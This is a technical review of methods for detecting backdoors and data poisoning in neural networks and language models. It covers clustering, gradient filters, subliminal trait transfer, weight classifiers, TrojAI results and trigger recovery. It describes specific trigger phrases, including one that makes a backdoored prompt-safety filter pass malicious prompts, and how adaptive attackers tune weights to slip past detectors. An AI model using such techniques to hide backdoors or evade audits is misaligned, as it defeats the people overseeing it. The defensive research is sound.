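In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) sort the activations for each label into two groups. They reduce each example's activations at the last hidden layer to ten numbers and apply k-means, which assigns each example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

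K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the auditor must decide if one of them is suspicious. A quick check is their relative size. Clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. The most reliable check, though slower, was to retrain the network without one cluster and use it to classify the examples left out. The retrained network mostly gave clean examples their existing label and poisoned ones the label of the class they originally came from.

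In a test on film reviews, the team added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. One of the two clusters held 479 reviews, and its most characteristic words included the signature and also "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews. The method identified every poisoned review and flagged no clean ones. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, it was nearly perfect, while clustering the raw images was right only 58.6% of the time.

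### Poison with correct-looking labels

The poisoned examples in these tests had wrong labels, which was much of the reason they stood out. An attacker can avoid this. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images with plausible labels and no visible trigger, and reports a test of spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The test favored the detection method, which was given the label to examine and could flag 135 images. For most pairs of categories, the method found no poisoned images, and for one pair it found almost half.

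Clustering has a similar weakness. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), it can't separate the groups well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, judged that detectors of this kind worked quite well in some circumstances but were not yet reliable, especially against more sophisticated attacks.

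For a model that writes code, a working program with a security flaw is the equivalent of a correct-looking label. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) fine-tuned three small models on about 1,200 pairs of a task description and a Python solution. In up to 20% of the pairs, it replaced the secure solution with an insecure one that did the same job but left the description unchanged, so there was no trigger.

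Both 2018 methods did badly. Improta measured them by F1, which combines the share of poison found with the share of flags that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best F1 was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for clustering, both with 20% poison. On entirely clean data, spectral signatures flagged 10% of the examples, and one version of clustering flagged 61%. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns without using a model, reached an F1 of 0.70. With 5% poison, it found 35 of the 60 insecure solutions and raised 80 false alarms.

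Real attacks may use less poison than that. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tested attacks on code models that do use triggers, and every attack succeeded 100% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Filters for large language models

A text generator has no short list of labels by which to group its training examples. If an auditor puts them all in one group, differences in topic and style can easily outweigh the effect of poison. Newer methods therefore use other signals. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute the gradient of each example at the model's output layer, before any fine-tuning on the suspect data. They take the 16 largest singular values $s_1, \dots, s_{16}$ of (part of) this gradient matrix, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, and calculate

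$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_l s_l}.$$

This spectral entropy is near 0 if one direction dominates the gradient and near 1 if the gradient is spread evenly across directions. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and payload from each one.

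They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The four kinds of trigger were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words spread over several parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. They compared their filter with CUBE, which clusters activations much as the 2018 method does, and GraCeFul, which clusters gradients.

| Filter | Detection rate across 16 tests | Average false positive rate on clean datasets |
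|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98.2–100% | 26.6% |
| GraCeFul | 88.5–100% | 20.6% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 2.8% |

All three filters removed the backdoor almost completely. In one test GraCeFul missed about 39 poisoned examples, too few to install the backdoor. The filters differ mainly in how much clean data they throw away. GradSentry kept its 100% detection rate when the share of poison varied from 1% to 90%, and when the attacker added ordinary sentences to the prompt and put part of the correct answer before the payload.

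These attacks may have been unusually easy to detect because the payload was always the same invitation to click a link. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) found that poisoned answers cluster together by wording alone, while clean ones are scattered. Answer length could also explain part of GradSentry's result. The gradient at the output layer is a sum with one term per predicted token, so adding a link to a short answer tends to spread out its gradient simply by making the answer longer. A payload as varied as Improta's insecure programs would be a harder test.

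A pre-training corpus is also far larger than 5,000 examples. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so a billion short examples would take roughly 230 to 580 days of processor time, which is feasible for a large developer. But a false positive rate of 2.8% would produce 28 million false alarms. Even the lowest rate in the study, 0.06%, would produce 600,000 false alarms in a search for perhaps 250 poisoned documents.

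### Tracing a bad output back to the data

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The classic tool is the influence function, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. Suppose that training has found weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss, and that one example $z$ now gets a little extra weight $w$. The best weights then shift by

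$$\frac{d\theta}{dw} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move in each direction. By the chain rule, the loss on a bad output $z'$ changes by

$$I(z, z') = -\nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

A large negative value means $z$ made the bad output more likely. The auditor can rank all training examples by $I$ to get a list of suspected poisoned examples.

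The exact calculation is impossible for a large model. With 7 billion weights, $H$ has $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which take up about 100 exabytes at two bytes each. Practical methods therefore use a rough approximation of $H$ or leave it out. They still need a gradient for every training example, which takes about as much compute as training on the data once. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is rarely true of language models.

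An auditor also needs a bad output to start from. Tran and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that influence functions do not directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no errors on ordinary inputs. Attribution is therefore most useful after an incident, or once an auditor has recovered the trigger by other means.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of a set of 5,000 instructions, fine-tuned three language models on the set, and then searched for the poisoned examples starting from prompts that set off the backdoor. Methods based on weight gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method based on the models' internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

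### Subliminal learning

All these methods look for a few bad examples among many good ones. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model trained on another model's outputs picks up a trait of that model, even though none of the outputs visibly shows it. This could affect any developer who trains on text that a model wrote or rewrote.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They give a "teacher" model a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) saying that it loves a certain animal, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply containing anything except such numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining replies and ask it about its favourite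 animal.

In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the model's usual system prompt. The share reached 97.9% when the student was trained and tested under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also found strong transfer in this model and ruled out the fine-tuning procedure as the cause.

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same base model. One explanation is that a model's weights link unrelated things, so the change that makes certain numbers more likely also makes "wolf" more likely, and a model with different weights has different links. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

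Divergence tokens carry part of the signal. These are the tokens at positions where a teacher with the trait and a model without it would choose differently. *Imprinting* (2026) compared a teacher that accepts harmful requests with one that avoids harm, and found that divergence tokens made up about 2% of positions. They were not explicit safety terms, and for the harm-avoiding teacher they were concentrated in function words such as "the" and "of".

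Excluding divergence tokens from training may not fully stop a model from picking up its teacher's trait. Earlier work found that it did, but *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that excluding the first divergence token in each example only weakened the effect. With 60,000 examples, the study's measure of the trait fell from 8.5 to 7.1, still far above the 2.0 measured with 10,000 untouched examples.

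Researchers disagree about how serious this is in practice. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and none for a more complex belief such as "AI is superior to humans". Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaks at an intermediate adapter size and disappears when all the weights are trained. They call it a fragile artefact of LoRA. But Hu, Koyejo and Potts produced it without LoRA by training only the table that turns tokens into vectors, even in models that had shown no effect under the usual method. A failed transfer in one training setup therefore doesn't show that a dataset is harmless.

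Fragility can also make the trait harder for an auditor to find. The student that mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the ChatGPT prompt did so in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. The ChatGPT prompt had in effect become a trigger, and an auditor who tested the student only under the usual prompt would have missed the preference.

### Recovering a hidden trait from the data

Reading the number sequences would tell an auditor nothing about wolves, and neither would a content filter. A model can still extract the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts look for the system prompt $s$ under which the original model, with its weights fixed, best predicts the $n$ replies in the dataset:

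$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, s),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the reply $y_i$ after the request $x_i$.

With unlimited unfiltered data, the teacher's own prompt is provably the best solution, and under mild conditions the only one. Nobody can search all possible prompts, so the SALVE method first trains 128 adjustable vectors on the data in place of the prompt. It then asks the model to put these vectors into words and builds up an answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict a sample of 256 examples.

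SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One recovered prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Five established prompt-search methods and two variants of them never identified the animal. An earlier method that, like SALVE, has the model describe trained vectors in words identified it in 17 runs. Hu, Koyejo and Potts also recovered traits from datasets that had failed to influence a student model, and from real preference data selected to make models flattering or misaligned.

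In the main experiments, all the data came from one teacher with one trait, and the auditor had the teacher's original model. It is unclear whether SALVE would work if such data were a small part of a mixed corpus. An auditor therefore needs a record of which model generated each dataset and under what instructions, because the text may not look suspicious.

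## Telling backdoored from clean models by weight statistics

Someone who downloads a model can rarely search its training data, but they have its weights. An auditor can collect models, some known to be clean and others known to be backdoored, compute statistics from the weights of each, and train a classifier on those statistics. The classifier then scores new models for signs of a backdoor. The auditor doesn't have to run the model or guess a trigger, but a high score doesn't reveal the trigger or payload.

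### From weights to a score

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, follow the usual steps:

1. Subtract a trusted reference to get the weight difference $\Delta W$ for each matrix. An adapter needs no subtraction, because its two thin matrices give $\Delta W = BA$ directly.
2. Compute features of each $\Delta W$, such as its size and its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$.
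3. Rescale the features to a common range and fit a classifier. In logistic regression, the score is $s = 1/(1+e^{-(c\cdot z+b)})$, where $z$ is the list of features. Training picks the coefficients $c$ and $b$ that bring $s$ close to 1 for backdoored models and close to 0 for clean ones.
4. Choose a threshold using labelled models that played no part in step 3.

Their detector takes five features from each of four attention matrices. The largest singular value and the Frobenius norm, $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$, measure the size of the change. The largest singular value's share of the total, $E = \sigma_1/\sum_j \sigma_j$, and the spectral entropy $H$ measure how concentrated it is. GradSentry computes the same entropy for gradients, but here it is not divided by its maximum. The fifth feature, kurtosis, is high when a few entries of the matrix are much larger than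 the rest. A change with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has $E = 0.8$ and $H = 0.64$, while one with 4, 3 and 3 has $E = 0.4$ and $H = 1.09$. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a backdoor to produce a change more like the first, because a backdoor is often a simple rule that links one trigger to one response.

These features take little compute for an adapter. If $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^{\top} = Q_A R_A$, where the columns of each $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors, then $R_B R_A^{\top}$ has the same non-zero singular values as $\Delta W$. For a rank-16 adapter, this matrix is 16 by 16 regardless of the model's size.

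If the clean and backdoored scores in step 4 don't overlap, the threshold goes a quarter of the way up the gap between them:

$$\tau = s^{\text{clean}}_{\max} + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(s^{\text{backdoored}}_{\min} - s^{\text{clean}}_{\max}\right).$$

If they do overlap, $\tau$ is the value that maximises the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

### The TrojAI competition

The largest test of such detectors was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in February 2019 and concluded with a final report in January 2026. In most of its competition rounds, research teams received labelled models for training their detectors, then submitted the detectors to a server that ran them on hidden models. The best detectors also ran on a third set, the holdout models. The rounds covered image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models.

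At first, the programme's main measure was cross-entropy, which is about 0.69 for a detector that always answers "50%". Teams passed an early round by scoring below half that value. The programme later switched to AUC.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested whether logistic regression on the weights was enough to tell backdoored models from clean ones. They subtracted the weights of the pre-trained model that the others came from and divided each array of weights by its standard deviation. They then kept the 25 arrays that best separated clean from backdoored models, and within those the 1,000 weights with the most informative AUC. A team from the research institute ICSI instead computed summary statistics of the weights and gave them to standard classifiers. The table shows both teams' AUC on hidden models,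 along with that of the best other entry that Huster and colleagues found on the leaderboard.

| Round | Task | ICSI | Huster and colleagues | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions about text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
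| 16 | Game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The ICSI detector processed all the language models of round 15 in about 50 minutes. Round 9, an earlier language round, was harder. It combined three tasks with three architectures, which left about 23 training models for each combination. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 example models for good results. They added the test models to their training set after the organisers released them, but still averaged only 0.77 on the holdout models.

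Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when a reference set is available, but performs much worse on large ones. In one comparison with the dataset and trigger type held fixed, detection became less accurate as models grew. They attribute this to large models' spare capacity, which allows a backdoor to consist of many tiny changes that look like ordinary variation. Overfitting may also contribute, since a larger model yields more features and the classifier then needs more examples to avoid it.

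The ICSI results end at round 18. In round 19, which used versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the winning detector ran the models instead of reading their weights and reached an AUC of 1.00.

### Detectors for adapters

Adapters look like an easier target, because an adapter file contains only the change to the base model's weights. Sun, Cong and colleagues (*PEFTGuard*, 2024) created 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a neural network classifier to tell them apart. The classifier reads whole $\Delta W$ matrices instead of summary statistics. When the training and test adapters were of the same kind, it was at least 98% accurate for seven base models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In one test, it reached 97% accuracy with 100 training adapters. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new classifier.

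Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used their 20 features to detect backdoored adapters for three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They calibrated a separate detector for each model on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector then classified 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters without an error.

This was a favourable test. The new backdoored adapters had the same two triggers ("cf" and "Important update:") and the same poisoning rates as the adapters used for calibration, and they changed only the layer that the detector examined. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but with a sample that small, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is still 5.8%, or up to 5,800 false alarms in a repository of 100,000 clean adapters.

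In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that turn Qwen2.5 models into filters for malicious prompts. The phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made a backdoored filter approve a prompt it should have blocked. Lelle scored each adapter by the standard deviation of the Frobenius norms of its 196 matrices, after adjusting each norm for the matrix's dimensions.

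| Base model | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 4, scoring 10.24–10.52 | 30, scoring 10.62–11.19 | 1.00 |
| 7 billion parameters | 4, scoring 5.78–6.32 | 19, scoring 5.73–6.42 | 0.65 |

(Scores are in units of $10^{-5}$.)

The main reason for the drop is the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting values and the order of its training examples. Poisoning raised the score by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that standard deviation in the larger one. Weak backdoors don't explain the drop. Six of the 19 backdoored adapters for the larger model were trained on only three or five poisoned examples, and most of their backdoors worked poorly, but the three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples responded to the trigger 96% of the time on average and had the same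 mean score as the clean ones.

Even the perfect separation at 1.5 billion parameters is hard to use with only four clean adapters. Lelle set the threshold at the highest clean score, so a fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above it and being falsely flagged.

The two 2026 studies also differ on which statistics best detect a backdoor. In the smaller model, Lelle found that size was the best signal and that several measures of concentration were close to guessing, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the reverse. In their study, the Frobenius norm alone averaged 0.57 to 0.61, and $E$ and $H$ did better. This may be partly because the adapters covered different parts of the model. Lelle's covered every layer and included the MLP matrices, which grew more under poisoning than the attention matrices did. The other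 study's adapters did not include MLP matrices.

Lelle's 0.65 is also far below what Sun and colleagues achieved on models of the same size. Their network used whole matrices and many more examples, while Lelle tested one statistic at a time. Larger adapters may therefore contain evidence of a backdoor that simple statistics miss.

### Backdoors or training recipes?

A classifier will use any consistent difference between the clean and backdoored models it is trained on. Researchers usually make these models in bulk, with a few datasets, triggers and training settings. The classifier may therefore learn to recognize poisoning only under those conditions, and miss backdoors made differently.

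TrojAI's two object-detection rounds are consistent with this suspicion. Round 10 used one dataset and two architectures. In round 13, the hidden models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. The AUC of Huster and colleagues' detector fell from 0.96 to 0.52 in that round.

Sun and colleagues trained their detector on adapters with one kind of trigger and tested it on adapters with the other kinds. The table shows the percentage it classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

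| Trained on | Fixed sentence | Rare word | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98 | 54 | 54 | 64 |
| Rare word | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Sentence structure | 61 | 57 | 99 | 95 |
| Biblical style | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Much of this failure comes from setting the threshold in the wrong place. The AUC for unfamiliar triggers was between 0.66 and 0.99, so backdoored adapters still tended to score higher than clean ones. When Sun and colleagues trained on three kinds of trigger and averaged three classifiers, they correctly classified 90% to 95% of adapters with the fourth kind.

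A change in the training method can hurt detection more. The detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters also worked on three variants of LoRA, but on a fourth, AdaLoRA, its AUC was 0.000, meaning that it scored every clean adapter higher than every backdoored one. A detector trained on AdaLoRA adapters was 100% accurate, so the weights did contain evidence of the backdoors. Lelle found a milder problem when the adapter rank changed. The threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32, though using a separate threshold for each rank fixed this.

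There is also evidence that detectors can work on triggers they were not trained on. Huster and colleagues trained small clothing-image classifiers with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. A detector trained on models with only one of these triggers identified models with the other at an AUC of 0.83 to 1.00. It had to sort the weights in each array by size first, because networks that start from random weights arrange their neurons in different orders. The dataset and architectures stayed the same, so the result does not show transfer between recipes.

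The TrojAI evaluators looked for the same weakness across the competition by running detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team's round 4 detectors did well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably well on round 3. In round 4, three of the second team's early submissions scored very well on the training models but badly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it beat the round.

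This shows that overfitting was common and that teams could reduce it. It is weaker evidence about weight statistics in particular, because the analysis covered all kinds of detectors and only image models. The analysis also scored detectors by cross-entropy, so some may have ranked the unfamiliar models correctly but scored worse because their probabilities were badly scaled.

These detectors pick up real effects of poisoning, but their scores are only meaningful for models made in much the same way as the examples used to build them. An auditor checking an unfamiliar adapter should first train clean and backdoored adapters on the same base model, with the same method and rank and a similar task. If that isn't possible, a low score is only weak evidence that the adapter is clean.

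Detection is even weaker against an adaptive attacker. Sun and colleagues simulated one who trains a copy of the detector and adjusts the adapter's weights to fool it. With moderate adjustments, 65% of backdoored adapters passed as clean. Their ordinary accuracy stayed at 97%, and the trigger still worked 79% of the time on average. Stronger adjustments let every adapter pass but cut the attack success rate to below 50%, which Sun and colleagues consider a substantial drawback for the attacker. However, an attacker can try many versions in private and needs only one that both passes and works.

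The method's main advantage is speed. Lelle's statistic takes under a second per adapter on an ordinary processor, so a repository could compute it for every upload. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a first screen, then running a slower search for the trigger in the models it flags. That search could provide direct evidence of a backdoor, which a score can't.

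## Reading what a fine-tune changed from the weight difference

The weight difference can reveal more than a classifier's score because it contains everything the model learned during fine-tuning. In each layer, some matrices read from the residual stream and others write to it. A backdoored model has to recognise its trigger and then produce its payload, so the trigger should leave traces mainly in the matrices that read and the payload mainly in those that write.

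### Finding the trigger without running the suspect model

Khilar looks for the trigger on the reading side, by ranking every token in the vocabulary by how much the fine-tune changed the model's reaction to it:

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted reference, here a clean fine-tune of the same base model, to get $\Delta W$ for the matrices that read the residual stream in the early layers.
2. Run the base model on each token $k$ after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and average the vectors that arrive at each layer $l$. This gives the token's typical input, $x_l[k]$.
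3. Multiply $\Delta W$ by this input. The length of the result is the token's salience.
4. Standardise the salience, using clean fine-tunes to see what is normal for that token.
5. Take each token's highest standardised score and return the token that ranks first, ignoring punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters.

Step 2 is needed because a token enters the first layer as a fixed vector, its embedding, and every layer then changes that vector. The auditor has to run only the base model, and only once. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes under fifteen minutes on one graphics processor.

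In each layer the method scans two groups of matrices separately: the attention matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the input matrices of the MLP. For a group of $n$ matrices with weight differences $\Delta W_1, \dots, \Delta W_n$, token $k$ has the salience

$$S_l(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl\lVert \Delta W_j\,x_l[k]\bigr\rVert,$$

and the standardised score is

$$z_l(k) = \frac{S_l(k)-m(k)}{d(k)}.$$

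Here $m(k)$ and $d(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's salience across the weight differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes. Five clean fine-tunes give ten pairs.

The test models answer questions about capital cities. Users suggest an answer, often a wrong one, and a normal model gives the correct answer anyway. In one backdoored model, the prefix "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with the user instead. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases containing that word until one triggers the backdoor.

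Khilar fixed the whole procedure in writing before applying it to models with new triggers. A recovery counted only if the single top token was part of the trigger. The method succeeded on all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the study leaves these out of its count of 14 out of 14 because that model had learned the question-answering task poorly.

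This is a strong result, but the 14 models contain only six different triggers. Part of the signal could also come from how often the trigger words appeared in the training data, which would make them easier to find. To make the test harder, the models were also trained to answer honestly after similar prefixes, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". Each trigger word appears in two of these prefixes as well as in the trigger, so "ledger" appeared about three times as often as "Basalt". In a development test with six other triggers, the number of triggers recovered fell from six to four when the reference model had also been exposed to the prefixes.

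### Why the scores need standardising

Salience is almost useless without step 4. When Khilar ranked all tokens by raw salience in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions in a given base model, whatever the training data, so tokens that lie along those directions get high scores in every fine-tune.

Suppose a common token has a salience of 9.0 in the suspect model, and clean fine-tunes give it 8.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardised score is only 0.4. If "ledger" has a salience of 3.0, against a clean average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its score is 6. Standardising therefore ranks "ledger" above the common token, reversing the raw order. The study tried both rankings on three models, and only the standardised ranking recovered the trigger, which it did in all three.

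Using each token's typical input instead of its embedding also helps when the trigger's traces lie deeper in the network. In a set of 12 models that included such cases, embeddings led to the right word in 8 and typical inputs in all 12.

The clean fine-tunes don't need to share the suspect's task. Training settings matter more, as they did for the trained classifiers. To check only whether a backdoor exists, an auditor can flag any model whose top score is higher than that of every clean reference model. At first, this test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the reference models. After Khilar rescaled every weight difference to a typical size, the test flagged none of the six and still detected all the backdoored models in that run.

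### What a recovered token proves

The traces this method finds are not the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method ranked the trigger first even though the backdoor had stopped working. A recovered token is evidence of what the model was trained on, but the auditor has to run the model to learn whether the backdoor works.

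Deleting the token from prompts can also defend against the backdoor. Across six backdoored models, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to 5% on average, with no loss of accuracy on other questions.

An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it. Khilar trained eight models, covering two triggers, to keep the statistic low, and the method failed on all eight. Evading it did not weaken the backdoors, which still worked every time, or reduce accuracy on ordinary questions, which stayed at 88%. In each model, a trigger token still ranked first at one of the scanned places, but it no longer ranked first overall. An auditor could list the top token from every place, but nobody has measured how many false leads this would produce in clean models.

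### Turning weight changes into words

The matrices that write to the residual stream can give clues about the payload. To choose its next token, a model compares its final vector with each row of the unembedding matrix $E$, which stores one vector per token in the vocabulary. The same comparison works for any vector $u$ in the residual stream. The product $Eu$ gives one score per token, and the highest scores show which tokens $u$ promotes. When $u$ comes from a weight matrix, researchers call this projecting weights onto the vocabulary.

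Earlier attempts had mixed results. Dar and colleagues projected the weight changes in a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned to recognise sentiment. They found words about sentiment in the matrices that read the residual stream, but not in those that write to it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did find the payload in the matrices that write to the residual stream in the adapters they studied, though mainly when a larger share of the training data was poisoned.

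*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) uses projection to check a fine-tune that a company has ordered from a supplier. The company writes a brief of a few sentences describing what the fine-tune should change, and the auditor looks for any other changes. In the main test, the model writes code for web requests. If the prompt contains a secret phrase such as "the Beech trial", a backdoored model writes code that sends the request to a different host, for example billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test.

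A script condenses the weight difference into one page with two tables of 40 rows. For the first table, it takes the top singular vectors of the change to each matrix that writes to the residual stream, along with the neurons that changed most. It projects these onto the vocabulary and lists the tokens that stand out, giving priority to those that rarely stand out in clean fine-tunes. A singular vector's sign is arbitrary, so this table can't show whether the fine-tune made a token more or less likely.

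The second table covers only the MLP of the last layer, whose output goes almost directly to the unembedding matrix. The script takes 115 tokens from the answers to six example tasks. For each token $a$, with embedding $e_a$, it computes

$$s_a = E\,\bigl(g \odot [\,m_1(e_a)-m_0(e_a)\,]\bigr),$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the last MLP before and after fine-tuning, and $g$ holds the scaling factors that the model applies before the unembedding matrix. The page lists the five tokens with the highest scores in $s_a$. In one backdoored model, the top token in the row for "test" was "invalid", and none of 22 clean fine-tunes raised it there. Most other rows contained punctuation and fragments of code.

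The page can't show the trigger because the script examines individual tokens and what the model writes after them, not the conditions under which the model writes those tokens.

### Letting a language model read the summary

Bulut's study grew out of experiments, described in two blog posts, that gave a leading language model the raw weights and tools to analyse them. Shown a backdoored and a clean fine-tune side by side, the model picked out the backdoored one in 17 of 17 pairs. When it judged fine-tunes one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored ones and none of 21 clean ones. It often noticed that the output had changed, but it didn't report a backdoor unless it could also find the trigger. Auditors rarely have a clean version of the same fine-tune, so the second test is closer to their situation.

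In the later study, Bulut gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the one-page summary, the brief and the six example tasks. GPT-6 Astra estimated the probability that the fine-tune did something relevant to security that the brief did not cover, and an estimate above 50% counted as a flag. All the fine-tunes in the main test came from Gemma 3 270M, which has 270 million parameters. Bulut fixed the prompt and the threshold before the test.

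For comparison, a short rule-based script searched the same page for new words in places where a host name or path belongs. Another method, the output comparison, ran the base model and the fine-tune on the six example tasks and their answers, then listed the tokens that the fine-tune had made at least twice as likely at some point in the text. This takes twelve runs and does not require a trigger.

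| Method | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the weight summary | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Rule-based script reads the weight summary | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | – |
| Language model reads the output comparison | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 |
| Simple threshold on the output comparison | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 | 25 of 48 |

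GPT-6 Astra described the change correctly in all 40 backdoored fine-tunes that it flagged from the weights. The model flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were missing. When the brief allowed the redirect, it flagged only one. A trained classifier can't tell an allowed redirect from a backdoor, because the weight change is the same whether or not the customer asked for it.

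If one fine-tune in a hundred had this backdoor, only about 28% of the fine-tunes flagged would actually have it, even though the false positive rate of 2.2% is low for a method that needs no backdoored examples.

The language model may add little to what the summary already shows. In the main comparison, which also included other clean fine-tunes and other briefs, it was right 92.8% of the time on average, compared with 88.8% for the script, and the difference was not statistically significant. It did raise fewer false alarms than the script, and it could read a brief written in plain language. A smaller model that ran locally flagged none of the backdoored fine-tunes.

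Running the models on six ordinary tasks worked better than reading the weights. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but training on poisoned examples also made "invalid" slightly more likely after ordinary prompts. The increase was too small to change the generated code, but it showed up in the probabilities. For full fine-tunes, the advantage of 46 over 40 could be chance ($p = 0.07$), but for adapters the advantage was decisive. The adapters in the test changed only attention matrices, so the last MLP stayed the same and the second table of the weight summary was empty. A summary that covered more of the attention changes might do better.

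How well the method works also depends on the kind of backdoor. Bulut designed the summary around redirects to a host ending in ".invalid". GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 redirects to ".localhost", but only 6 of 15 backdoors that added a request and none of 12 that changed one character of the host name. Another language model proposed two new kinds of harmful rule, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 2 of the 16 fine-tunes with those. It found 15 of 16 of the main backdoors when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but 11 of 16 when 4% were. The study did not test lower rates or an attacker who knows the method.

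### Watching for the changes while the model runs

The singular vectors of a weight difference can also help an auditor or operator decide what to watch for in a model's activations. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, write each weight difference as

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. They keep the 20 vectors $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ for each of two matrices per layer, the ones through which attention and the MLP write to the residual stream. Then they run the fine-tune on ordinary conversations. For each $u_i$, a monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activations, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. If a later prompt falls outside any of these ranges, the monitor flags it.

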